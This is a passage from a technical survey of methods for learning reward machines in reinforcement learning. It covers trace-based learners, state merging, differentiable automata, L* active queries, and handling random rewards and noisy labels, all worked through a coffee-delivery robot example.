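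Suppose a coffee episode ends in success at the first delivery and in failure if the agent knocks over a plant. Then *coffee, office* is a goal trace, *coffee, plant* is a dead-end trace and *office* alone is an incomplete trace. The smallest automaton has four states: start, carrying coffee, success and failure.

An inductive logic programming system, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples, finds the transitions. As in JIRP, the agent calls the learner again when an episode contradicts the current automaton. The rules can contain conditions such as "coffee and not plant", which cover many combinations of labels at once, whereas a plain transition table needs an entry for each combination. The method suits tasks with a definite end, but it has no natural way to describe tasks in which a robot earns rewards of different sizes along the way or keeps earning a reward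 for every lap.

### When the smallest machine is useless

All of these methods look for a machine that explains the rewards. If the agent cannot see everything relevant, such a machine may not contain the memory the agent needs. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small world of three rooms and a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie, and it sees only the room it is in.

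A reward machine with one state reproduces every reward, because the label for eating a cookie always gives a reward of 1 and every other label gives 0. But the agent has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which room it has already searched, and a single state can't record either. More data would not help, because this machine always predicts the reward correctly.

A three-state machine is enough for the agent to act optimally. The agent presses the button in the initial state, checks the blue room in the next, and goes to the green room in the last. However, a learner searching for such machines directly would have to find the best policy for every candidate before comparing them.

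Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine that makes the observations predictable. They call a machine perfect if, for every history,

P(o′, r | history, a) = P(o′, r | o, u, a),

where o is the current observation, u the machine's state, a the action, and o′ and r the next observation and reward. For the cookie world, a perfect machine has four states: there is no cookie, there is one in an unknown room, it is in the green room, or it is in the blue room. They prove that an optimal policy for a perfect machine is optimal for the original problem. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can have only finitely many different beliefs about the hidden state and the labels are detailed enough.

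Estimating these probabilities for every candidate would take a lot of computation, especially with images, so the method only records which labels can follow which. For each step of each trace, it counts the different labels that ever followed the same combination of machine state and current label, and takes the logarithm of that count. It then adds up the logarithms and selects the machine with the lowest total, considering only machines within a maximum number of states that the designer chooses.

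When an agent is in the hallway, six labels can come next under the one-state machine: the hallway again, the orange room, and the green or blue room with or without a cookie. The penalty for this step is log 6, about 1.79. If the machine's state records that the cookie is in the green room, then an empty green room and a cookie in the blue room are impossible. That leaves four labels and lowers the penalty to log 4, about 1.39.

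The shortcut loses information about probabilities. If a second button made the cookie appear in the green room nine times out of ten, the agent would benefit from remembering which button it had pressed. But the cookie could still appear in either room after either button, so a machine that remembered the button would not get a better score.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tried exact solvers and local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a machine and keeps those that improve it. Local search with restarts found the best machines, better than those from the search they had used in 2019. In three partially observable worlds, agents with learned machines clearly outperformed A3C, PPO and ACER, standard deep reinforcement learning methods that used recurrent networks as memory.

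### Separate machines for rewards and observations

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) returns to finding the smallest machine, but pairs the reward machine with a transition machine, which predicts the next observation instead of the reward. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward by sitting on a sofa after visiting a toilet in another room, which it needs a key to enter. The smallest reward machine has two states, which record only whether the agent has visited the toilet. The smallest transition machine tracks the key. The agent uses its current observation and the states of both machines.

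Wu and colleagues find each machine by merging states with an adapted version of RPNI, a 1992 algorithm. It starts with the tree of all recorded prefixes and tries to merge each node into a state it has already accepted. A merge fails if it would give two different outputs for the same situation, either immediately or further down the tree. A node that cannot merge with any accepted state becomes a new state.

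On the five coffee traces, the node after *office* joins the start. The node after *coffee* cannot, since *office* earns 1 there and 0 at the start, so it becomes the second state. The node after *coffee, office* cannot join either state, so it becomes the third. The last two nodes to place, after *coffee, office, office* and *coffee, office, coffee*, join the start because no trace contradicts this. The resulting machine has the right number of states and reproduces all five traces. But any label after a delivery returns it to the start, so it predicts a second reward if the robot re-enters the office and then fetches and delivers another coffee.

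State merging takes polynomial time. This does not conflict with Gold's result, because the method does not always find the smallest machine. It does find the smallest machine if the traces visit every state, use every transition, and contain evidence against every wrong merge. The coffee traces lack some of this evidence, so the method found the right number of states partly by luck.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with two others on small grids. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate and colleagues, 2023) treats the automaton state as the unseen variable of a hidden Markov model, estimates its transition probabilities, and derives an automaton from them. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) encodes the machine as an integer linear program and uses a solver to find it.

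| Grid and task phases | State merging | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, three phases | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4, four phases | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5, five phases | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

Every task ended with a rewarded action in the last phase because the hidden Markov method can handle only rewards of this form. Wu and colleagues left out the local search of Toro Icarte and colleagues, saying that its run time and quality depend on tuning.

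They also tested their method on a random 25 × 25 grid. From 1,000 traces, it found a transition machine with 7 states and a reward machine with 2 in about seven minutes. An ordinary Q-learning agent with machines of these sizes then converged to the optimal policy. The order of the two searches matters because the method normally adds the transition machine's state to each observation before it looks for the reward machine. Without this step, the reward machine also had to account for hidden changes in the environment, and it grew to 218 states. With ten times as many traces, it still had 15 states.

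However, the method works only in deterministic environments, where two different outcomes in the same situation prove that something in the past matters. In a random environment, the difference may be due to chance, so a single mismatch cannot rule out a join.

### Learning what changed the environment

The temporal-causal method of Corazza and colleagues, released in September 2026, allows some randomness but needs help from a person. It covers environments whose behaviour changes permanently after a certain sequence of events. In their main example, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four gene sites and a medicine cell. The patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, with other visits allowed in between, and tend to improve afterwards.

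The reward depends only on the current symptom level, which the agent can see, so, as in the cookie world, a machine could explain the rewards without remembering the gene sites. A person therefore supplies two markers, one event that can occur only before the switch and one that can occur only after it. The markers do not occur at every step, but a rise in symptoms proves that the switch has not happened yet, and a fall that the medicine does not explain proves that it has.

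From there, the method follows JIRP. The agent starts with a one-state automaton that never predicts a switch. Whenever a marker contradicts the automaton, a SAT solver finds the smallest automaton that fits all stored contradictions. An extra constraint makes the switch permanent.

In a second task, the agent controls traffic lights on a road with three junctions, and a regular pattern of signals attracts more cars. Here the agent has to learn the pattern in order to avoid it. Corazza and colleagues trained each agent 50 times for 500,000 steps. In the table, DQN is a deep Q-learning agent that sees either the last four observations or only the current one.

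| Agent | Return, gene therapy | Return, traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned automaton | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Correct automaton from the start | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| DQN, four observations | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without memory | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| DQN, one observation | 10.6 | 29.3 |

In gene therapy, all 50 runs ended with the correct five-state automaton. In traffic, every run ended with a seven-state automaton that was correct about the switch in every history that can occur before an episode ends. The solver ran an average of 2.2 times per run in gene therapy and 4.6 times in traffic, so learning the automaton took the agents very little computation.

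The limit of four observations does not explain most of the large gap to DQN in traffic. Corazza and colleagues checked this and found a fixed cycle of signals that needs no more than four observations and earns 63.2. The DQN agent could therefore have done almost as well as the agent with the automaton, but its training did not find such a policy. The best possible policy earns 68.3, so the agents with automata also had room to improve.

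### Automata trained by gradient descent

The methods so far need somebody to provide the labels. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the labels and the automaton together from raw observations and rewards. They replace every discrete choice with probabilities, which gradient descent can adjust.

A neural network turns each observation into probabilities p₁, p₂, … for the possible labels. The automaton has a table Tⱼ for each label j, containing the probabilities of moving between states. If the row vector q gives the current probabilities of the automaton states, the next ones are

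q′ = Σ pⱼ · (q Tⱼ),

with the sum over all labels. Another table turns q′ into probabilities for the possible rewards, and training makes the recorded rewards as likely as possible. If the coffee automaton starts in *no coffee* and the network is 80% sure that it sees coffee, the automaton moves to *has coffee* with probability 0.8 and stays where it was with probability 0.2. A temperature setting pushes all these probabilities towards 0 or 1, so that the result approaches an ordinary automaton.

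The designer fixes the number of states in advance, so the method does not search for the smallest machine. With five labels, the transition tables have 125 entries for 5 states and 4,500 for 30 states. The policy receives the state probabilities along with the observation.

Dewidar and Umili tested the method on tasks where the agent had to visit several items, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent saw either its coordinates or an image of the grid. Over five runs per task, it generally received more reward during training than agents with recurrent networks. The advantage was largest in tasks with items to avoid, perhaps because visiting one brings an immediate penalty. Using 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. But they gave the method the true number of labels, which a designer who needs to learn the labels would not normally know. Higher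 rewards also do not show that the learned automaton matches the task.

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, use the same kind of differentiable automaton, mainly to learn the labels when a person already knows the rule. They report better results than recurrent networks and transformers on image sequences and on tasks with history-dependent rewards. Their automaton can in principle also be trained from data, but it was known in advance for these results, so they don't measure how well the method infers an unknown one.

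### Recurrent networks that keep their own memory

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next, so it could learn to track the automaton state even if nobody builds an explicit automaton. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested how often this happens. The agent faces a hidden automaton that reads one symbol per step. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the environment picks the rest at random, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Because the agent sees every symbol, it could in principle compute the state.

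Allchin knew each automaton, so he could compare the agent's success with the best possible. He also trained a linear classifier to read the true state from the network's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the network has probably not stored the state in an easily usable form.

The network could represent the states. When trained directly to name the current state, it reached 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as in training. Rewards alone often did not teach it to track the state. One task was to finish with an even number of 1s, which takes only two automaton states. With A2C, a simple learning algorithm, the agent did no better than random play, even after five times as much training. With PPO, a stronger algorithm, the network learned a good part of the state. But on a counter with 11 states, the network trained with PPO recovered only about a third as much information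 about the state as one that also received the true state as a training signal.

Of 103 random permutation automata, 86 failed the test for the hidden state, compared with 20 of 50 other automata, so this structure is a useful warning sign. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so earlier states can always be worked out from the current state and the symbols read since. An automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd is an example. The coffee machine is not, because the label *coffee* leads to *has coffee* from both *no coffee* and *has coffee*. Permutation automata probably fail more often because later random symbols obscure the effect of an early choice on the final reward.

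Only 2 of the 106 agents that failed to store the state reached 85% of the best possible success. So an agent that does well has usually learned the state, at least in these small tasks. But some agents stored the state and still acted poorly.

An explicit learner avoids part of this difficulty because it only has to find an automaton that fits the recorded symbols and rewards, not work out which early action deserved credit. Allchin did not compare the two approaches directly, but he tried both on an automaton that checks whether a binary number is divisible by 7. RPNI recovered the seven-state automaton exactly, while the recurrent agent trained with PPO reached only about 65% of the best possible success, with large differences between runs. RPNI had an advantage, though, because it was given examples labelled by the program that implements the rule, while the agent had to find its own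 examples and learn to act at the same time.

Allchin also improved the recurrent network's performance on a five-state counter by adding an observation that revealed the state at one step in ten and was noise otherwise, and training the network to predict it. Success rose from about half of the best possible to 93%. The observation alone raised it to 90%, but the prediction task also helped the network store the state more clearly. Like the cookie agent, the network learned more about the hidden state from its observations than from the reward alone.

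## Learning a reward machine by asking questions of the environment

A learner that works from recorded traces depends on what the robot happened to try. Four more short traces would have settled the coffee task, but the learner could not request them. An active learner chooses which sequences to test. The standard algorithm for this is L\*, which *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced as a game in which the learner asks two kinds of question of a teacher who knows the automaton.

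- A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. For a reward machine, it asks which rewards follow a particular sequence of event labels.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposed machine and the true one differ.

### The observation table

L\* stores the answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a sequence of labels that may have occurred so far, and each column to a suffix that may come next. Each cell contains the last reward the robot earns when the suffix follows the prefix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different machine states, because at least one suffix earns a different last reward after each of them. If their rows are equal, L\* treats them as the same state until it finds evidence that they differ.

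The upper part of the table holds the prefixes that represent states, and the lower part holds those prefixes extended by one label. The learner checks two conditions before proposing a machine.

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise, some transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks, and the learner moves that prefix up.
- The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same extra label. Otherwise, they are different states, and the learner adds a column that separates them.

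In the coffee task, c stands for *coffee* and o for *office*. In the version for machines with outputs, the upper part of the table starts with only the empty prefix, and there is one column for each label.

| Prefix | then c | then o |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 0 |

The row for c differs from the row for the empty prefix, so the table is not closed. The learner moves c to the upper part and asks about its extensions. The row for cc equals the row for c, and the row for co equals the row for the empty prefix. The table is now closed and consistent, with two distinct rows, so the learner proposes a two-state machine. This machine rewards every delivery of a fresh coffee, and is the same wrong machine that fitted the first four recorded traces.

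The teacher replies with the counterexample coco, for which the true rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 and the proposed machine outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. L\* adds this sequence and all its prefixes to the upper part. The empty prefix and co have equal rows, but if a coffee is appended to each, the office then earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. This makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds the suffix co as a third column. This table groups the prefixes with equal rows.

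| Prefixes | then c | then o | then co | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty), o | 0 | 0 | 1 | no coffee |
| c, cc | 0 | 1 | 1 | has coffee |
| co, coc, coco, coo, cocc, cococ, cocoo | 0 | 0 | 0 | delivered |

The three distinct rows give the correct three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it. The learner has asked 28 different membership queries and two equivalence queries. Because an episode reveals the reward at every step, twelve episodes are enough to answer all 28 membership queries. The episodes cover the four short traces that the recorded data lacked.

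Neither kind of query would be enough by itself here. The first closed and consistent table contained only correct answers and still produced a wrong machine. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes more generally that finitely many membership answers usually do not identify the target. Each counterexample forces at least one new distinct row, and there can never be more distinct rows than true states, so a machine with n states allows at most n − 1 wrong proposals. The total number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. Gold's hardness result does not apply because it concerns a learner that cannot choose its data.

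Counterexample length matters in practice. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) notes that the teacher is free to choose among counterexamples. A counterexample of 100 labels could add 100 prefixes to the table, most of them useless. A common refinement uses binary search to find the one prefix that matters, which takes about seven membership queries for 100 labels.

### When the environment has to answer

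In reinforcement learning, there is no teacher who knows the machine, so the robot has to answer each membership query itself by making the sequence happen and recording the rewards. From (2, 2), it needs 19 moves for coco and 31 for the longest of the 28 queries. If moves can fail, an unwanted label may occur and force the robot to start again. Some queries also depend on chance. In the cookie world, each press of the button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. A query in which it appears in the green room ten times in a row succeeds in one of 1,024 attempts on average.

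To answer an equivalence query, the agent acts on its current machine until a reward contradicts it. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, observe that such counterexamples arise naturally as the agent learns its policy, while membership queries require a deliberate search. But finding no contradiction does not prove that the machine is correct. A machine that is wrong in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of going 300 episodes without a contradiction.

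A limit on the number of states makes an exhaustive test possible. If the true coffee machine has at most three states, the robot can expose any error in the two-state proposal by testing all 16 sequences of four labels. If it may have up to ten states, the robot needs to test all 2,048 sequences of 11 labels.

### Planning the answer to a query

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) treats each membership query as a planning problem. The agent knows the environment's states, transition probabilities and labelling function, but not the Mealy machine that produces the rewards. A step without a label earns a fixed default reward and leaves the machine's state unchanged. The agent can reset the environment and the machine to their initial states at any time.

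To answer a query of k labels, the agent plans in an MDP whose states are pairs (s, i), where s is the environment's state and i is the number of query labels that have already occurred. A wrong label leads to a reset, and the goal is to reach any state with i = k. The agent can use either of two planning methods. MAX maximises the probability α that a single attempt succeeds, so the agent has its answer after n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. MIN minimises the expected number of steps, including those in failed attempts and resets.

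MAX and MIN can give different plans. Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while a shortcut takes 6 steps and succeeds half the time. If the robot discovers a failure only at the end, it needs an average of 25 steps to succeed by the safe route and 12 by the shortcut, not counting resets. MAX therefore gives the safe route and MIN the shortcut. STORM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, computes either plan in polynomial time.

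Once the table is closed and consistent, the agent builds the proposed machine and computes the policy with the highest average reward per step. Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an agent following this policy either earns the predicted average in the long run or finds a counterexample. However, a wrong machine can still predict this average correctly. For example, if the robot could earn much more by delivering mail, but its machine predicts no reward for mail, it will keep delivering coffee and earn the predicted average.

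A domain expert therefore supplies an average reward that the agent should be able to reach. If the agent's best predicted average is lower, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. As long as the expert's value does not exceed the true optimum, the agent will, with probability 1, eventually earn at least that average, though it may settle for a poor policy if the value is too low. If the value exceeds the optimum, the agent never stops searching.

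The experiments used three grid problems in which moves failed 5% of the time. In the treasure problem, the agent had to obtain a map, find equipment or a guide, collect the treasure and sell it. In the office problem, it delivered mail or doughnuts that people had requested. The cube problem was a small grid with two kinds of labelled cell. The agents used MIN throughout.

| Problem | Best possible average reward | Expert's value | Membership queries, on average |
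|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure map | 9.884 | 9 | 835 |
| Office deliveries | 0.383 | 0.3 | 6,060 |
| Cube | 0.1624 | 0.15 | 850 |

Rens and colleagues report that their method learned the correct machine in each problem. In the office problem, it found a smaller machine than the one they had drawn, because theirs contained two pairs of equivalent states. It also earned far more reward than a deep Q-learning agent, but the comparison was uneven because the Q-learning agent did not know the transition probabilities and its memory stored how often each past label had occurred but not in what order. They report an average of between 152 and 509 counterexamples per problem, although L\* should need fewer than one per machine state, so these figures probably count something other than rejected machines.

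*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) describes an earlier version that pursued one label of the query at a time and simulated continuations to choose each move. On a treasure-map task, it learned the correct machine in every trial, whether moves worked 75%, 85% or 95% of the time. Less reliable moves mainly reduced the reward the agent collected afterwards, from an average of 1,459 at 95% to 495 at 75%. These averages do not account for the moves the agent spent answering queries, which were not counted towards its budget of 2,000 moves.

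### Learning without a known environment

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) dropped the assumption that the agent knows the transition probabilities. It combined two reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and R-max, with two automaton learners, L\* and EDSM. R-max estimates the transition probabilities and treats any action the agent has not tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, which makes the agent explore. EDSM learns from stored traces by merging states, favoring the merges with the most evidence.

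In the L\* combinations, the agent tries to perform each queried sequence. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records that the sequence earns no reward. For an equivalence query, it first looks for a counterexample among its stored traces and then continues exploring. When the automaton changes, Q-learning replays the stored traces to fill its new table. R-max can keep its estimated transition probabilities because the automaton's transitions are deterministic.

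Gaon and Brafman prove that both L\* combinations converge to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that the underlying algorithm converges and keeps choosing every action in every state with at least some fixed probability. L\* makes a bounded number of queries, and this exploration eventually answers each of them. The proof also requires every queried sequence to be possible. It does not cover the limit on attempts, because giving up on a query can put a false answer in the table. They have no such proof for EDSM, where a single wrong merge early on can spoil the automaton.

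They first tested the four combinations on a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms and the environment has no state. One reward, for example, required pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. L\* did much better than EDSM because the agent could perform any sequence of pulls. Without an automaton, the learned policy always chose the same arm and earned nothing.

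The second test was a 5 × 5 grid with two stains to clean and two pieces of fruit to pick. Every action worked only 60% of the time, and each agent trained for 25 million steps.

| Reward | With L\* | With EDSM |
|---|---|---|
| Picking fruit once all stains are clean | no significant progress with R-max | close to optimal with R-max after about 8 million steps |
| The first such pick, with the reward three steps late | poor | optimal with Q-learning after about 3 million steps |
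| Picking fruit straight after two moves to the right | optimal after about 10 million steps | stuck below the optimum |
| Both the first and the third reward | partly successful | partly successful |

If a query requires ten successful actions in a row, only 0.6% of attempts succeed. The automaton in this test also took complete environment states as input, including the positions of the robot and the fruit, so almost any slip made the query fail. Gaon and Brafman blame the missing traces for the large automata that L\* produced, which overfitted one map. Event labels make such queries easier. If the coffee robot slips while crossing an empty floor, it loses a step but does not trigger a wrong label.

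### Rewarding the agent for answering

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also assumes an unknown environment, but its agent learns how to answer queries. The agent keeps one set of Q-values for earning the task's real reward under the current machine and another for answering the current query. For the second set, it receives an artificial reward of 1 each time the next label in the query occurs, so it can collect 4 for coco regardless of the task's real reward. The incentive is imperfect because unwanted labels in between carry no penalty, so the agent can collect all 4 in an episode that does not answer the query.

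Each query also includes the rewards, so the agent asks, for example, whether coco can earn 0, 1, 0, 1. The answer is no as soon as one reward differs. If 500 episodes do not settle a query, the agent provisionally answers no and corrects the table if it later observes the trace, so a false answer does less harm than if it were permanent.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if episodes have at least 2^(m+1) · (n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n is the number of machine states. For the coffee task, this minimum is about 268 million steps. The longest query takes only 31 moves, so the condition is far stricter than this task needs.

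They compared the method with JIRP, a SAT-based learner that uses whatever traces the agent collects, and with two other baselines. Their agents converged after an average of about 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0 million steps in three office tasks, and after about 190,000 and 170,000 in two Minecraft-like tasks. JIRP converged only in the third office task, after about 4.5 million steps, and the other baselines never converged. Training stopped after 250,000 to 6 million steps, so slower methods might have converged with more training. They claim in the introduction that the method was at worst 88.8% faster than any baseline, but that figure appears to be the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5 million steps, which amounts to only about 11% fewer steps.

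### Choosing between queries and recorded data

Querying gives the learner the evidence it needs, but the agent must be able to act in the environment, restart it and produce chosen sequences. A learner that uses recorded traces needs no further access to the environment, but it has to guess where the traces have gaps. Wu and colleagues consider learning from recorded data harder, but more useful in practice when interaction is limited.

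Rare sequences are a problem because the agent must eventually stop trying to produce them. Suppose the coffee robot fails to produce the sequence coffee, coffee, office and records a reward of zero. The row for two coffees then matches the row for none, so the learner infers that a second visit to the coffee machine makes the robot lose its coffee. Recorded traces would at least show that the learner had no evidence about the effect of a second visit.

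Dangerous sequences are a more basic problem, because L\* tries every label in every machine state it finds. If *plant* is the label for knocking over a plant, the robot must knock it over at least once without coffee, once with coffee and once after the delivery. Rens and Raskin describe a battery assembly process in which one sequence of steps could later make the battery explode. A reward machine could mark that sequence as dangerous, but the agent might have to carry it out for L\* to learn this. Rens and colleagues leave open how to learn safely. Records of a past accident can provide the same evidence without the agent having to repeat it.

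Some sequences cannot be repeated without a reset. The reward machine for the coffee task never leaves *delivered*, so after its first delivery the robot can test only what happens from that state. A reset is possible in a simulator, but not with a customer who remembers having already tipped the robot.

Other sequences can never occur. For example, a query may start with *office* when the only way to the office passes the coffee machine. Rens and Raskin allow any answer in this case, since no policy can use it. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that several machines can describe the same reward and differ only on sequences that the environment does not permit. However, careless answers can still make rows differ unnecessarily, which gives the machine more states than it needs. The agent may also be unable to tell an impossible sequence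 from a rare one unless it knows the environment's transitions.

An agent can combine the two approaches by searching its records before it acts. The robot can answer 8 of the 28 membership queries from the five recorded coffee traces, and the fifth trace is the counterexample to the two-state machine. The robot could answer the remaining 20 queries with 11 new episodes.

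## Telling memory from randomness, hidden dynamics and wrong labels

When the coffee robot goes east from (2, 2), towards the office, it sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. In the coffee task, this was always because the reward depended on the history. In general, at least four things can cause such a difference, and a larger reward machine is the right remedy for only one of them.

- The reward has a memory. The second time, the robot had already delivered its coffee.
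- The dynamics have a memory. The office door opens only after the robot has rung a bell. The second time it had not, so it stayed at (2, 2).
- The reward is random. The customer sometimes forgets to tip.
- A label is wrong. The sensor reported *coffee* both times, but the second time the tray was empty.

The quickest check is to compare the next observations. If the robot ended up in the office one time and outside the door the other, the reward may depend on where it arrived. In that case, either the dynamics depend on earlier events or the robot slipped by chance. Only more episodes can show whether the outcome is correlated with anything that happened earlier.

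If the robot arrived in the office both times, the next step is to compare the labels. A reward with a memory can explain the difference only if the two episodes had different labels before the move. A deterministic reward machine starts both episodes in the same state, and from any given state the same label always leads to the same next state and the same reward. Two traces with identical labels and different rewards therefore rule out every deterministic reward machine over these labels, however large. In that case, the reward is random, a label is wrong, or something relevant happened that no label describes.

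Later rewards help distinguish random rewards from wrong labels. Suppose the sensor misses the robot's first coffee. The trace shows *office* with a reward of 1, followed by *coffee, office* with a reward of 0. Both rewards look wrong, but one missing label explains both. If the customer instead decided at random each time whether to tip, the errors would not be paired in this way.

More episodes help only if the robot sometimes does something for which the explanations predict different results. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that data from a fixed behaviour policy may otherwise never be enough to tell two models apart.

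### When a learner expects exact rewards

JIRP, the SAT-based learner, tries larger and larger machines until one fits its sample. If the sample contains two traces with the same labels and different rewards, no machine of any size fits them and the search never ends.

Noise can also make the machine larger than necessary, even when the traces are consistent. Suppose the customer tips slightly different amounts, such as 0.93 and 1.04, and no two recorded episodes share the same labels. Some machine fits all the traces, but each of its states can output only one reward for *office*, so a hundred different tips need at least a hundred states. Three would be enough if the learner ignored the small differences. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), the extended version of a 2022 conference paper, describes both failures.

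### Random rewards

A stochastic reward machine has a probability distribution over rewards on each transition instead of a single number. The labels still determine the machine's state exactly, and chance affects only the reward. Two such machines have the same optimal policies if their expected rewards agree at every step of every label sequence, so the learner needs to find only the average rewards.

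A simple way to find them is to repeat each surprising episode until the average reward at each step is clear, then give the averages to JIRP. Corazza and colleagues use this method as their baseline. The method works if the agent can reproduce an episode on demand, which is difficult when moves can fail.

Their main method, SRMI, needs no repetition, but somebody has to supply a bound ε on how far a reward can stray from its average. A recorded reward r then fits a transition with average μ if

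|r − μ| ≤ ε.

Suppose the customer pays between 0.8 and 1.2 for the first coffee and nothing otherwise, so that ε is 0.2. Rewards of 0.85 and 1.1 can belong to the same transition, because an average reward of 1 is within 0.2 of both, but rewards of 0 and 0.85 cannot, because no number is within 0.2 of both. The learner therefore still has to separate paid visits to the office from unpaid ones, and needs the same three states as before.

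When an episode contradicts the current machine, SRMI proceeds in three steps.

1. It tries to repair the machine by shifting the averages and leaving the states and transitions alone.
2. If that fails, a constraint solver looks for the smallest machine that fits all the contradicting traces within ε. The formula is JIRP's, with a real-valued variable for each average.
3. It estimates the averages again from all the recorded traces that fit the new machine.

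For symmetric noise, the last step uses the midpoint between the largest and smallest reward on each transition, because the mean could be more than ε away from some of the rewards. For rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2, the mean is 0.9, which is 0.3 away from the largest reward, while the midpoint is 1.0, which is within 0.2 of every reward.

Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI converges to an optimal policy if noise never masks a difference in average reward, meaning that any two reward distributions that fit together into a window of width 2ε must have the same average. This condition fails for a customer who pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The bound ε must then be 0.5, and a one-state machine that predicts 0.5 for every visit to the office fits every trace, with or without coffee. SRMI therefore suits rewards whose amount varies, but not rewards that sometimes fail to appear.

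SRMI was tested on two tasks, with ten runs per method. In the first, an agent has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices fluctuate. SRMI reached the optimal policy sooner than the baseline, which repeated each contradicting episode 20 times. JIRP ran out of time while searching for ever larger machines. Without noise, all three methods did equally well, so SRMI's tolerance of noise did not hurt performance when it was unnecessary.

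The second task was a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling. Its labels recorded every transition in full, so the same trace rarely occurred twice. The baseline got stuck collecting samples, even though it needed only five per trace. JIRP timed out again, while SRMI learned the optimal policy.

A machine with random transitions is a better model of the customer who tips half of the time. In the probabilistic reward machines of Velasquez and colleagues, the label *office* could lead from *has coffee* to *delivered* with a reward of 1 half of the time and a reward of 0 otherwise. Corazza and colleagues describe this approach as one for noise that takes finitely many values.

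Random transitions can also represent a chance event that affects several rewards. Suppose the customer is in a good mood on half of all days and tips for every coffee on those days. A probabilistic machine can move at random to a *good mood* or a *bad mood* state and stay there. A stochastic reward machine draws each reward independently, so it predicts the same chance of a second tip whether or not the customer paid the first.

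*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dohmen and others learn probabilistic machines with an adapted version of L\*. Each query in this setting takes more than one episode to answer, because the learner has to estimate how often each reward follows a sequence.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label does more lasting damage than a random reward because it can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Even good sensors are often wrong about rare events. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office floor with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor detects 99% of real coffees and stays silent in 99% of the other cells. When it reports a coffee, the probability that there is one is only

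(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65,

because the 106 other cells offer so many opportunities for a false alarm.

Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps these probabilities instead of turning each label into a yes or no. It extends the logic-programming method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which sorts episodes into goal, dead-end and incomplete traces. Prob-IRM requires each episode's outcome to be known for certain, even though the events along the way are uncertain.

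Prob-IRM first draws ten possible versions of each trace. If there is a 0.65 probability that the robot fetched coffee, and it then certainly entered the office, six or seven of the ten versions will typically be *coffee, office* and the rest *office* alone. Versions that occur more often receive more weight. The method also balances the weights across the three kinds of trace, because an untrained agent produces many more failures than successes.

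A solver then looks for the machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus the total weight of the traces it gets wrong. If another transition would add 6 to this sum and the traces that need it have a total weight of only 5, the solver leaves it out, so a few sensor errors do not enlarge the machine. Prob-IRM allows up to ten states from the start, because the usual search for the smallest machine would not work here. The solver could always return a tiny machine that gets the difficult traces wrong.

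During an episode, the agent cannot be sure which state the machine is in. It keeps a probability for each state, updates these probabilities after every step, and passes them to the policy along with its observation. After a single report from the coffee sensor, it would assign a probability of about 65% to having coffee.

One surprising episode no longer justifies changing the machine, since the sensor may have been wrong. Prob-IRM takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the actual outcome, and learns a new machine only if the average over recent episodes exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%. It adopts the new machine only if its total cost is lower than the current machine's.

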